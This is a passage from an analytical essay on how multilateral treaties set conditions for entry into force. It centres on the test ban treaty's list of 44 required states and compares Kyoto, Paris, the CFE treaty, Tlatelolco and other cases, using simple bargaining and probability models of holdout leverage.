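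The draft did not settle the argument. Two groups of government experts, which met under UN auspices in 2014–15 and 2017–18, considered requiring either a set number of ratifications or ratification by particular states, and they agreed on neither. A government that wants India and Pakistan bound from the first day still has reason to list them. The obvious objection is that the test ban treaty has not taken effect because some of the states it names have not ratified it.

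From 2009 on, Pakistan used the conference's consensus rule to keep these negotiations from starting. A better entry-into-force clause can remove a state's veto over the finished treaty, but not a veto over the talks.

Johnson draws a more practical lesson from 1996, that negotiators addressed the clause too late. They gave it little attention for more than two years because in earlier talks, including those on chemical weapons, such clauses had been settled easily at the end. By the time they saw the danger, the most determined governments had fixed their positions and the deadline was weeks away. She also blames the all-or-nothing approach of several key states, which left very little room for an agreed alternative.

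### What a holdout can charge

The five-state example from the case for naming states can also show what a veto is worth. Each state that complies gives every state a benefit of 1, and four of the states each bear a cost of 3 if they comply. With all five on the list, the fifth state joined when its cost was 4, but here its cost is 6.

If all five comply, the fifth state receives 5 in benefits and pays 6, so it loses 1 by joining. If all five must ratify, it refuses, the treaty fails, and everyone gets 0. The others can rescue the treaty by paying the fifth state to join, and a payment of 1 would cover its loss. But the other four gain 2 each, or 8 together, only if it ratifies, so it can demand up to 8 and still leave them no worse off than if the treaty failed.

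| Rule and payment | Each of the four gets | The fifth gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four states; the fifth stays out | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| All five by name; no payment, no treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five by name; the four pay 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 7 |
| All five by name; the four pay 4.5 | 0.875 | 3.5 | 7 |
| All five by name; the four pay 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the four states and the fifth split the gains from a deal evenly, the four pay the fifth 4.5. Each of the four then keeps less than the 1 it would have had under a rule requiring any four states to ratify. Any payment above 4 leaves them worse off than if they had gone ahead without the fifth.

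A treaty of four is also worth more than a treaty of five, because the fifth state's compliance costs it 6 and produces only 5 in benefits for the whole group. The list therefore forces the group to pay for compliance that costs more than it is worth. This result depends on the numbers. If the fifth state's tests or emissions did more harm than the others', its compliance would be worth more, and paying for it might make sense. Supporters of the 1996 list thought this was true of India.

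The four may also not know the fifth state's real cost. A state whose cost is 4 would gain 1 by joining, but it can claim a cost of 6 and ask for compensation. Suppose the four think there is a probability *q* that its cost really is 6, and it demands a payment of *d*. If they pay, they keep 8 − *d* between them. If they refuse, they get 8 if the state is bluffing and gives in, and 0 if it is not, which averages 8(1 − *q*). Paying is better whenever *d* is less than 8*q*.

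So even if the four think a bluff is three times as likely as a genuine objection (*q* is one quarter), they should pay any demand below 2. The bluffer risks little, because if the four refuse, it can still ratify and collect its 1. Under the rule of any four, its claims about its costs would not matter, since the treaty would go ahead without it.

Once the treaty names all five states, each of them can stop it, and each can claim that the treaty would burden it more than it appears to. A state that ratifies early gives up this bargaining position, so every named state has some reason to ratify last.

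Chinese officials have apparently reasoned in this way. In *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, Johnson describes talks in Beijing in October 2012, where she asked why China had not ratified after more than twelve years. She learned that the government had seriously considered ratifying before the United States, in the hope of helping the treaty through the US Senate. It decided against this because it expected American politicians to accept the gesture and give nothing in return, and thought China would lose leverage, as it believed Russia had by ratifying in 2000. On this account, China was willing to join but withheld ratification to keep its leverage.

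### The odds against a long list

Each additional named state is another government that might refuse to ratify or fail to get the treaty through its parliament. Suppose each state on a list has a 95% chance of ratifying within some period, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of states, which is about 77% for five states and about 10% for 44. For the longer list to have the same 77% chance, each state's chance of ratifying would have to be about 99.4%.

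These figures are a simplification because governments do not decide independently. In Johnson's 2013 account of the test ban treaty, China was waiting for the United States, Indian officials saw no point in reopening their own debate until both had ratified, and Pakistan had tied its position to India's. If the US Senate had approved the treaty, the odds of ratification would have risen for all three. When states' decisions are linked in this way, the chance that all 44 ratify can be far higher than 10%, and it reaches 95% in the extreme case where they all make the same decision. The same links mean that one refusal can delay several other states.

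The assumption of equal chances is no more realistic. Peru was always more likely to join than North Korea. If 39 of the 44 states were certain to ratify and the other five each had an even chance, independently of the rest, all 44 would ratify only about 3% of the time. However the states' decisions are linked, the chance that all of them ratify cannot exceed the chance that the least willing one does. When negotiators listed a state that had just announced its refusal, they made the treaty very unlikely to take effect, whatever the other 43 did.

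### Russia and the price of the Kyoto Protocol

A state can gain the power to stop a treaty without being named as a required ratifier. The main hurdle to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 taking effect was ratification by industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to the official figures that governments attached to the report of the Kyoto conference, the United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions, Russia for 17.4% and Japan for 8.5%. None of them could block the protocol alone, because that required a share of more than 45%.

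In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty needed ratification by countries that had produced at least 55% of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The remaining countries had produced 63.9%, so the treaty could not take effect if countries with more than another 8.9 points stayed out.

| Industrialised countries that stay out | Share that remains | Is 55% still possible? |
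|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

From then on the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Japan fell just short of being able to block it alone, but could do so with almost any other sizable reluctant country, such as Australia or Canada.

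Russia soon used its position to win a concession. In July 2001, governments meeting in Bonn agreed on how much credit each country could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, and limited Russia to 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. At the Marrakesh conference that November, Russia got its limit raised to 33 million. This weakened the treaty, because every extra credit allowed more emissions.

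It then waited another three years. The protocol only required Russia to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed. Russia had little to do and could expect to sell its unused allowance, although for much less without American buyers. Even so, in December 2003 Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, said that Russia would not ratify the protocol in its existing form because it would hold back economic growth.

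In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The EU had wanted much higher gas prices inside Russia but settled for a gradual increase. At the press conference, Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway on trade and that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

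Russia's behavior looks much like that of the state with a cost of 4 that poses as one with a cost of 6. It is hard to be sure, since Illarionov seems to have believed what he said and the Russian government was divided. The WTO talks also proceeded partly for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and Russia did not join the WTO until 2012. But Putin himself linked the talks to ratification, and Russia ratified within six months of the trade deal.

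Kyoto supports both sides of the argument about named states. Its weighted threshold did not stop a holdout from demanding concessions, but it did let the protocol survive the loss of its largest emitter, the United States. Had the drafters required the biggest industrialised countries to ratify by name, the protocol could not have taken effect after the United States rejected it in March 2001, whatever concessions Russia was offered.

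### Troops in Georgia and Moldova

A state can also demand something unrelated to the treaty's text in return for ratifying. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons for two groups of states, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact soon dissolved, and at a summit in Istanbul in November 1999 the treaty's thirty members signed an adapted version with a limit for each country. It could take effect only when all thirty had ratified.

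Russia promised at the same summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close or negotiate over its bases in Georgia. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises. Russia ratified it in 2004, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did so around the same time, but no NATO member has.

Here the great power, Russia, ratified early, and the NATO members held out. As the clause's defenders would predict, it kept the new limits from binding Russia alone. It also meant that Russia gained nothing by ratifying. By late 2007 Russia had closed most of its bases in Georgia, but the status of one was still disputed, and Russian troops remained in Moldova. That December Russia suspended its participation in the original 1990 treaty. The adapted version never took effect, and Russia withdrew from the original in 2023.

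NATO governments did not use their position cynically. They wanted Russia to keep its promise to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which had not agreed to host them. They may have got part of what they asked for in Georgia, at least until the war of August 2008, but they lost an arms control treaty that they also said they wanted. The larger NATO members could not have saved the treaty by relenting, because Georgia and Moldova were among the thirty states that had to ratify it and could have blocked it themselves.

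### States that were not asking for anything

Russia was willing to ratify Kyoto, and NATO members the adapted treaty, if their terms were met. Other pivotal states have held up treaties without setting any terms, either because they did not want the treaty or because their governments could not get it through parliament.

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it in March 1992. To take effect, it needed twenty ratifications, including those of Canada and Hungary, which kept the treaty documents, and every signatory that had to accept eight or more flights a year. This last group included Russia, Belarus and Ukraine as well as the larger NATO states. The United States ratified in 1993, but Ukraine did not ratify until 2000, and Russia and Belarus completed their ratifications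 in November 2001. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002, nearly ten years after it was signed.

There is little sign that Russia was holding out for a concession. Its government had signed willingly, but members of parliament worried about the cost and about allowing NATO to spy. Ratification became possible after elections in December 1999 produced a parliament friendlier to the government. In the meantime the signatories carried out hundreds of trial flights by agreement, so the delay did less harm than its length suggests. Waiting worked because Russia's leaders wanted the treaty and lacked only the votes in parliament.

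The United States has often been in the same position over the test ban treaty, with a president in favour but too few supporters in the Senate. In such cases, the demands for concessions may come from within the country. Johnson writes that the Obama administration won Senate approval for New START, a 2010 arms treaty with Russia, largely by promising a reported 85 billion dollars to the nuclear weapons laboratories and related programmes. Some of the loudest opponents still voted against it. She doubted that money would work again for the test ban, because the laboratories had already received theirs. Foreign governments waiting for the United States to ratify have even less influence over senators than over presidents.

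The only condition India set in early 1996 was a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear powers were certain to refuse. In August it was willing to drop even that if it was left off the list. Since India then wanted only to stay outside the treaty, the other states had no terms they could meet to bring it in. Indian officials told Johnson in January 2013 that their country "would not stand in the way" of the treaty's entry into force, and some thought that it might now suit India's interests, but they were still waiting for the United States and China to ratify first. Some also suspected that if India joined, Pakistan would still want political or economic benefits from Washington before it signed.

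## Clauses that require key states without giving each one a veto

Treaty drafters can choose something between the test ban treaty's list and a plain count of sixty ratifications. A clause can require ratification by most of the important states, or it can require all of them for a time and then let the states that have ratified bring the treaty into force without the rest. These clauses protect early ratifiers less than a full list does, and some still give a single state a veto.

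### Some of a named group

Under Article XXI of its 1956 Statute, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not start until eighteen states had ratified, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any two of the five could therefore stay out without stopping the agency, but any three could block it. Four of the five were Western allies, so the Soviet Union needed two of them to block the agency, and the agency could not start without at least two of them.

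The United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) gives the date of each ratification. The Soviet Union ratified in April 1957. By 16 July nineteen states had ratified, but the Soviet Union was still the only one of the five named states among them. If any eighteen ratifications had been enough, the agency would have started that day without the United States. The other four named states all ratified on 29 July, and the Statute took effect the same day, nine months after it opened for signature. All five wanted the agency, so this case doesn't show how the clause would have worked if one of them had refused.

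The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopts conventions on working conditions, most of which take effect once any two members have ratified. For two conventions on working hours in coal mines, from 1931 and 1935, both ratifications had to come from a list of members, but any two on the list were enough. The ILO's *Final provisions of Conventions* explains that such lists are meant to ensure ratification by a minimum number of the countries most directly concerned.

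No single country could have blocked either coal convention, yet neither ever took effect, and the ILO withdrew both in 2000. Coal producers competed for customers, so a government that ratified alongside only one rival would have raised its own mines' costs while the other producers kept theirs down. The requirement was easy to meet but gave very little protection to a government that ratified first.

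Twelve of the ILO's maritime conventions also counted only ratifications from listed members. In some of them, the stated purpose of the conditions is to encourage early ratification. Three of the conventions, adopted in 1946, 1949 and 1958 on wages, hours and crew sizes at sea, never took effect. The 1958 convention on plantation workers also had a list, but it was in force within two years. Removing any single state's veto helps only if enough of the listed states want the treaty.

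### A share of the total

A weighted threshold requires ratification by states that together make up a set share of some total, without naming any of them. The Paris Agreement on climate change required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol had used the same two numbers, but its percentage covered only industrialised countries, which gave Russia so much leverage once the United States had left.

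The UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* (2015), a table from the secretariat of the UN climate convention, lists official emissions shares of 20.09% for China and 17.89% for the United States. Blocking the agreement took more than 45%, so no single state or pair of states could do it. But if China and the United States had both stayed out, only 62.02% would have remained, and Russia's 7.53% would then have been enough to stop the agreement. In that case, the members of the European Union, with 12.08% between them, could also have stopped it by acting together, but India, with 4.10%, could not have.

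China and the United States ratified in early September 2016. By 21 September, 29 states with 40.12% of emissions had joined, and China and the United States accounted for all but about two percentage points of that share. *Paris Agreement Nears Entry Into Force* (Harvey, 2016) reported that 31 more states submitted their ratifications that day, bringing the total to sixty. The emissions condition was not met until two weeks later, and the United Nations' *Paris Agreement, Paris, 12 December 2015, Entry into Force* (2016) set the start for 4 November, less than eleven months after the agreement's adoption.

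The choice of data affects which states can block a weighted threshold. For the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC used each country's latest official report, which dated from 2013 for the United States but from 2005 for China. China's emissions had since grown a great deal, so newer figures would have given it more blocking power. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required ratification by states with two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption, but the text did not define that total. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), the depositary had to have the figures confirmed before announcing that the protocol was in force.

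The Hong Kong convention of 2009, which sets safety and environmental rules for breaking up old ships, shows how a weighted threshold can make particular states indispensable. It had three conditions:

- at least 15 states had to join;
- their merchant fleets had to make up at least 40% of world tonnage;
- their yards' capacity to recycle ships, measured by each state's best year in the last ten, had to equal at least 3% of their own fleets' tonnage.

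In *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, counted 17 states with 29.77% of the world fleet. Their recycling capacity was 13.95 million gross tons, or about 3.3% of their fleets, which was enough to meet the third condition at the time. But they still needed more ships to reach 40%, and each fleet that joined would raise the recycling requirement, which would be 17.2 million gross tons at 40%.

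Five countries did about 98% of the world's ship recycling, and two of them, India and Turkey, had already joined. The missing 3.3 million could realistically come only from Bangladesh, China or Pakistan, so the convention needed at least one of those three to join, although its text named none of them.

The third condition also gave supporters with big fleets a reason to wait. According to Lloyd's Register's *Bangladesh puts sub-continent on notice* (2023), an industry commentator said in 2019 that Liberia backed the convention but held off because its huge fleet would make the recycling target harder to reach. Liberia and Bangladesh both joined on 26 June 2023 and met the last conditions. They brought membership to 22 states with 45.81% of world tonnage, according to Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention*.

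The convention took effect two years later, sixteen years after its adoption. Pakistan had joined by then, so the parties included four of the five big recyclers, according to the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. China had not joined, so the convention would still not be in force if the drafters had required all five to ratify.

### Seven states under four rules

To compare the clauses, suppose seven states hold all of some dangerous capability: A has 30%, B 22%, C 15%, D 12%, E 9%, F 7% and G 5%. The states can form 21 different pairs.

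| Rule for entry into force | Single states that can block | Pairs that can block | Smallest share the treaty can start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven by name | All seven | All 21 | 100% |
| Any five of the seven | None | None | 48% |
| States holding at least 80% | A and B | 15: every pair with A or B, and also C–D, C–E, C–F and D–E | 80% |
| Any five, including A or B | None | A–B only | 55% |

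Under the five-of-seven rule, no one or two states can block the treaty, but it could take effect without A and B, which together hold more than half the capability. The 80% rule prevents this, but it gives A and B a veto each, just as naming them would. It also lets D and E block the treaty together, though they hold only 21% of the capability between them.

The highest threshold that gives no single state a veto here is 70%, because A holds 30%. But if A refuses under a 70% rule, exactly 70% remains, so each of the other six gains a veto, even G with its 5%. At 60%, A's refusal would give a veto to B, C and D, but not to the smaller three. Drafters therefore need to work out which states could block the treaty after the most likely refusal as well as before it.

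The last rule in the table resembles the IAEA's. It guarantees that at least one of the two largest states, A and B, joins, and they can block the treaty only if both refuse. However, it gives A no assurance that B will be bound. If A and B are rivals and each will accept limits only if the other does, only a rule requiring both to ratify will satisfy them.

### Letting the ratifying states go ahead

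A waiver keeps the demanding condition in the text but allows ratifying states to set it aside. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, was to take effect once every state in the region and certain outside powers had ratified. But any ratifying state could waive those conditions and be bound at once with the others that had done the same. Once eleven states had waived them, they could set up the treaty's agency, and they reached that number in 1969.

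Brazil ratified in 1968 without using the waiver, so the treaty did not bind it. Its rival Argentina had not ratified. In 1994 Argentina ratified with a waiver, and Brazil added its own a few months later. Brazil had waited 26 years for Argentina without delaying the treaty for Mexico or any other state. Cuba, the last state in the region, did not ratify until 2002. If the treaty had required every listed state to ratify, with no waiver, it would not have taken effect until then.

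Other treaties leave the decision to a meeting if too few states join. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 could take full effect only once exporters with at least 80% of cocoa exports and importers with at least 60% of imports had joined. Côte d'Ivoire, which grows more than a third of the world's cocoa, could have prevented this alone. But if the agreement was not in force by September 2002, the UN Secretary-General had to convene the governments that had ratified it or promised to apply it provisionally. Those governments could bring it into force among themselves, in whole or in part.

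The governments met in London in June 2003 and put the agreement into force from that October. According to the United Nations handbook, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 never met their full conditions for entry into force. In this field, governments have treated the stricter threshold as a goal and relied on the looser rule to get agreements started.

A treaty can also let ratifying states decide when it takes effect without naming any of them. The 1979 constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization required eighty states to ratify it, consult one another and then confirm that they agreed to bring it into force. They could wait if the states that had ratified so far seemed too few or too poor to pay for the organisation. Once more than eighty had ratified, no single state could hold up the decision.

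### The waivers that failed in 1996

Several governments wanted a clause like this in the test ban treaty. Australia suggested listing the essential states but letting each ratifying state waive the list for itself, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does. The main objection was that a test ban needed a shared monitoring network, whereas Tlatelolco can work with only a few members because each arranges its own inspections with the IAEA. Australia expected early members to rely on their national equipment until the whole treaty was in force. According to Johnson, some non-aligned states thought this undermined the reason for having a multilateral treaty.

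A conference of ratifying states could have set up the network jointly. The American version of that idea required all five recognised nuclear powers to ratify first, which China called "a kind of political discrimination" against them. India disliked having the five named as a special category. Australia proposed the conference again in a complete draft treaty in February 1996. Iran's draft adapted the other American suggestion, which was to require only a high percentage of the listed states to ratify. Critics replied that Iran's treaty could take effect without three of the eight states that mattered most. A percentage rule has this weakness because it gives every listed state, whether India or Peru, the same weight.

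Ramaker's plan of 20 June, which set a strict list for five years and a less demanding requirement afterwards, came closest to meeting these objections. Under earlier proposals the ratifying states had to act to bring the treaty into force, but under his it would have taken effect automatically unless one of them called for a conference. Johnson thinks a version of this could have succeeded if it had been in the May draft. But the plan was new and complicated, and the deadline was only eight days away. It also kept the list of states hosting monitoring stations, and India was already threatening to leave that list.

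Supporters of a softer clause never agreed on one text. Only a Canadian proposal for a "political conference" survived. It became the Article XIV meetings, which have no power to waive the requirement that every listed state ratify.

Better organisation might not have been enough, because the two sides wanted incompatible things. Pakistan and China insisted that the treaty not take effect without India, while a waiver was useful mainly because it would allow that. Some delegations explored conditional ratification as a way around this, but nobody formally proposed it. Under this approach, a worried state ratifies but is not bound until another particular state has ratified too. Some governments had ratified labour conventions this way between the wars. Pakistan could then have protected itself without making every other state wait for India.

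### Provisional application

States can also keep a strict condition and apply the treaty provisionally until they meet it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required every signatory to ratify. The Soviet Union broke up before they all had, and several of its successor states needed more time. The members agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally from 17 July 1992, and inspections began. Belarus and Kazakhstan completed their ratifications that autumn, and the treaty formally took effect on 9 November.

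The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty after 1947, could fully take effect only when governments accounting for 85% of the listed territories' trade had accepted it, and they never did. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, agreed instead to apply it provisionally from January 1948, provided that all eight signed up by a set date. The start thus depended on a short list of required states, and other countries joined later. Any member could leave at sixty days' notice, but the provisional arrangement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it.

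In both cases the important states wanted to begin, and the formal condition was only slow or hard to meet. The test ban treaty, by contrast, faces open refusal. Austria proposed in 1995 that if the treaty was still not in force two years after the first ratification, the ratifying states could meet and decide to apply it provisionally. Other delegations asked whether that decision would bind a ratifying state that had voted against it, but the delegations did not settle the question.

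In 2009 Johnson drafted an agreement to apply everything in the treaty except the entry-into-force article. It would include all ratifying states unless they opted out, and states that had only signed could opt in by notifying the depositary. A state could leave only by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests, whereas simple notice is normally enough. Johnson intended the agreement as a last resort, for use around 2012 if only one or two listed states still refused to ratify. Nine listed states still have not ratified, and no such agreement exists.

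States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally among themselves without the holdouts' consent, but the holdouts don't have to take part. If the ratifying states tried it now, the ban would bind Britain and France but not the other seven nuclear-armed states. Some governments ratified knowing that the treaty's own clause prevented this, and they might well opt out.

### Starting early, with a way out

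A treaty can also take effect early, then release its members from some or all of their duties if particular states have not joined by a certain date. Such clauses are rare. Ramaker's June plan included a similar right to postpone membership. The United States had earlier wanted members to have the right to leave the test ban after ten years, regardless of who else had joined, but Johnson records that it dropped this in January 1995.

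The clearest example is the Second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. Article 4 limited the guns of new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches. But if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept this limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The treaty took effect that July without Japan, which could no longer block it. The other powers could now match any larger guns Japan built.

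The Americans had waited for Japan's answer, and they fitted their next battleships with 16-inch guns. The British had wanted their ships sooner, and by the time the clause released them from the limit, they had already ordered 14-inch guns for five new battleships. Changing the guns would have meant a long delay, so all five went to sea with the smaller ones.

An exit right also puts less pressure on a holdout than a strict list does. In the earlier example of five states, four could comply without the fifth and still gain 1 each. They would have no reason to use a right to leave after three years, so the fifth could expect to keep benefiting without complying. A clause that ended the treaty automatically would be a stronger threat, but if it took effect, the four would lose their gains.

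### The risk to states that go first

Defenders of strict lists can object that each of these clauses brings back part of the danger that naming states was supposed to remove. In the example of seven states, suppose that C's only serious rival is A. Under the five-of-seven rule, C could be bound while A was free. Lower percentages and conferences that decide by majority vote create the same danger. C might therefore refuse to ratify until it had seen what A would do, and the treaty would lose C even though A had no veto. The coal conventions failed in roughly this way, although no state had a veto over them.

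Weighted thresholds are also weak because they usually apply only when a treaty first takes effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless it provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement stayed in force throughout the period in which the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Early ratifiers therefore could not rely on the threshold to keep a large state in.

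States face different dangers, so they don't all need the same protection. If every listed state must ratify before the treaty takes effect, Mexico has to wait because Pakistan is worried about India. Under an individual waiver, or with a right to postpone membership, Pakistan can wait for India while Mexico goes ahead. Brazil used the Tlatelolco clause to wait while other states went ahead. This works well when the treaty is useful with only some of its members, but badly when the states that choose to wait are the ones whose weapons the treaty was meant to limit.

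A right to withdraw can protect a state that joins before the named states do, if the steps it has promised can be reversed. Drafters can help by ordering the duties so that members begin with reversible steps, such as suspending work or exchanging data of little military value, and scrap equipment or open secret sites only after the named states have joined. The US Navy followed this order with the ships it had to scrap under the Washington treaty. Lost time is harder to recover, because a state that halts a programme for three years while its rival continues will still be three years behind if it leaves the treaty.

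## Whether participation conditions bring other states in

Supporters of strict clauses expect a government to ratify more readily if its duties begin only when its rivals' duties do. Researchers have looked for this effect in ratification records, a survey of climate negotiators and laboratory games. The games provide the strongest evidence for the effect, but only when the group needs every player. The rest of the evidence mostly concerns how many states must ratify, and none of it measures whether naming a particular state makes that state more likely to join.

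### Pledges that count only if others pledge

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that minimum participation rules make it easier for multilateral treaties to win ratifications. Its starting point is that governments hold back from joint efforts when they are unsure whether others will do their part. It treats the rules as what economists call provision-point mechanisms, schemes that go ahead only if contributions reach a target. For example, when a crowdfunding campaign returns everyone's money if it falls short, people can pledge early without fear of paying for a project that never happens.

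A treaty that needs any sixty ratifications is like a fundraising campaign that collects pledges only if they reach a target, because a pledge from anyone brings the target closer. The test ban treaty is more like a campaign that goes ahead only if 44 particular people contribute. An early contributor is just as safe, but if one of the 44 refuses, nobody else can take their place. So even good evidence that thresholds speed up ratification would support a list of required states only as a way to protect early ratifiers.

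Ratifying also has a cost at home, even when the treaty does not yet bind anyone. A government may have to spend months and many favours getting a treaty through parliament, and it wastes them if the treaty never takes effect. A model in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) can be applied to this problem. Each of *N* parties can veto a proposal and keep a private gain *s*, or refrain and receive a larger benefit *b* if nobody else vetoes. If a party thinks each of the others will refrain with probability *q*, independently, then all of them will do so with probability *q* raised to the power *N* − 1. It should refrain only if

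*b* × *q*^(*N* − 1) ≥ *s*, or equivalently *q* ≥ (*s*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

For a named state, *s* can stand for the political difficulty it avoids by not ratifying, and *b* for what it gains once the treaty is in force. The table shows how confident the state must be that each of the other named states will ratify for its own ratification to be worthwhile.

| Named states | If ratifying costs a tenth of the gain | If ratifying costs half the gain |
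|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 84% |
| 8 | 72% | 91% |
| 44 | 95% | 98% |

With 44 named states, even a government that would lose little by ratifying must be almost sure that every other named state will ratify too. In practice, governments can watch each other and ratify in turn, which removes some of the uncertainty but gives each a reason to go last. A long list can therefore cause delay even if no government is bargaining or acting in bad faith. A few governments that might not ratify matter much less under a numerical threshold.

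The same paper includes simulations of a related game in which players learn by trial and error. Support for admitting members gradually as a remedy was limited. It made more difference to start with a strategy the experimenters had already checked, and groups that did so passed every proposal in the final period.

### What ratification records show

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues at Uppsala University (2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to test whether treaty design is related to the "ratification gap", the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. They looked at the number of verification mechanisms, whether an agreement had provisions on compliance and disputes, and whether it had two parties or more than two. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with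 more demanding verification had a slightly smaller gap.

This study came out of a two-day research event and did not test conditions for entry into force. Those conditions are easy to add for four well-known treaties, but so few cases cannot prove much.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed to take effect | Signatories that have not ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | About 5% |
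| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Any 50 | 17% |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 | 22% |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Five, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | 27% |

The test ban treaty has the strictest condition and by far the smallest gap. Supporters of the clause would predict this, since a state gives up little by ratifying a treaty that binds nobody. But the ban added almost no obligations for most signatories, because the NPT already bound them. The Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, requires governments to change how they license weapons exports. States have also had less time to ratify the two newer treaties, though age cannot explain the Outer Space Treaty's large gap.

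The measure also overstates the test ban treaty's success in getting states to ratify, because the 5% leaves out states that never signed, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. Counting every state, 35 of the 44 on the list have ratified, or 80%, compared with about 95% of the states not on it. This gap does not necessarily mean that being listed deterred states, because the negotiators chose a criterion that would include every state with a nuclear option to give up. Still, if the clause did reassure governments, it was most effective with those whose ratification was not required for the treaty to take effect.

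### Strict conditions go to the harder treaties

A fair comparison would need treaties that differ only in their conditions for entry into force, but negotiators do not choose those conditions at random. In *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper at Temple University, Diallo (2014) coded 74 multilateral treaties: 21 on the environment, 20 on security, 21 on human rights and 12 on economics. Diallo rated a treaty "high" if particular states, or states from a specified group, had to ratify before it took effect, and "low" if a set number of ratifications from any states was enough.

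Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a high score, although Diallo had expected them to be among those with the most demanding conditions. The likely reason is that a government can stop torturing prisoners without losing anything to a neighbour that carries on. A government that cuts emissions or gives up a weapon may well lose by acting alone, so it has reason to want others to do the same. Diallo concluded that negotiators set more demanding conditions where free riding is a greater danger.

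If strict conditions go to the treaties that states are most tempted to avoid, those treaties may attract fewer ratifications even if the conditions help, which would distort any simple count. Diallo considered another explanation, that drafters copy the clause from earlier treaties on the same subject. This would make comparisons easier, because drafters would have chosen some of the clauses out of habit rather than because the problem was difficult. The coding also groups weighted thresholds with lists of named states, so it does not distinguish Kyoto's rule from the test ban treaty's.

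Other provisions in the same treaty can also distort the comparison. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) covers more than 200 global environmental treaties. Precise obligations reduced the number of states that ratified, while monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered financial or technical help attracted substantially more states, and procedures for settling disputes also increased participation to some extent.

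The Montreal Protocol had a weighted threshold for entry into force, and it later acquired a fund to help poorer members replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Nearly every state joined. A study that recorded the threshold but left out the fund would overstate the threshold's effect by counting states that joined for the money. The results from Bernauer and colleagues cannot separate the two effects either, because the main design features they tested did not include conditions for entry into force.

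### What climate negotiators preferred

If conditions reassure governments, their diplomats should ask for them. *Minimum participation rules in international environmental agreements* (Kesternich, 2015) analysed a worldwide survey in which delegates to the UN climate talks chose among rules for a future treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want many members before the treaty took effect. Those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition, mostly formerly communist states, wanted a low emissions threshold so that the treaty could start without them.

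The small countries' answers fit the argument that participation conditions reassure states. Their own cuts achieve very little unless many others join, so they want to know that others have joined. But a demanding condition also postpones their obligations, so a government that hoped to do nothing would have given the same answer.

The transition countries' answers are more surprising, because these countries apparently preferred that the treaty not depend on them, as India did late in the test ban talks. Russia had profited from being indispensable to Kyoto, so countries like it had reason to ask for a high threshold. But a state with a veto also gets the blame and the pressure when a treaty stalls, and some governments seem to decide the veto isn't worth it.

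When a government presses for a rule that lets the treaty take effect without it, negotiators can take this as a warning that it may be planning to stay out. Naming it among the states that must ratify will not necessarily change its mind.

The survey records delegates' preferences, which depended on their countries' positions. ZEW, the German research institute that published it, therefore expected participation rules to remain controversial among the key players. These preferences don't show whether parliaments later ratified more quickly under the rule their diplomats preferred.

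### Groups that set their own threshold

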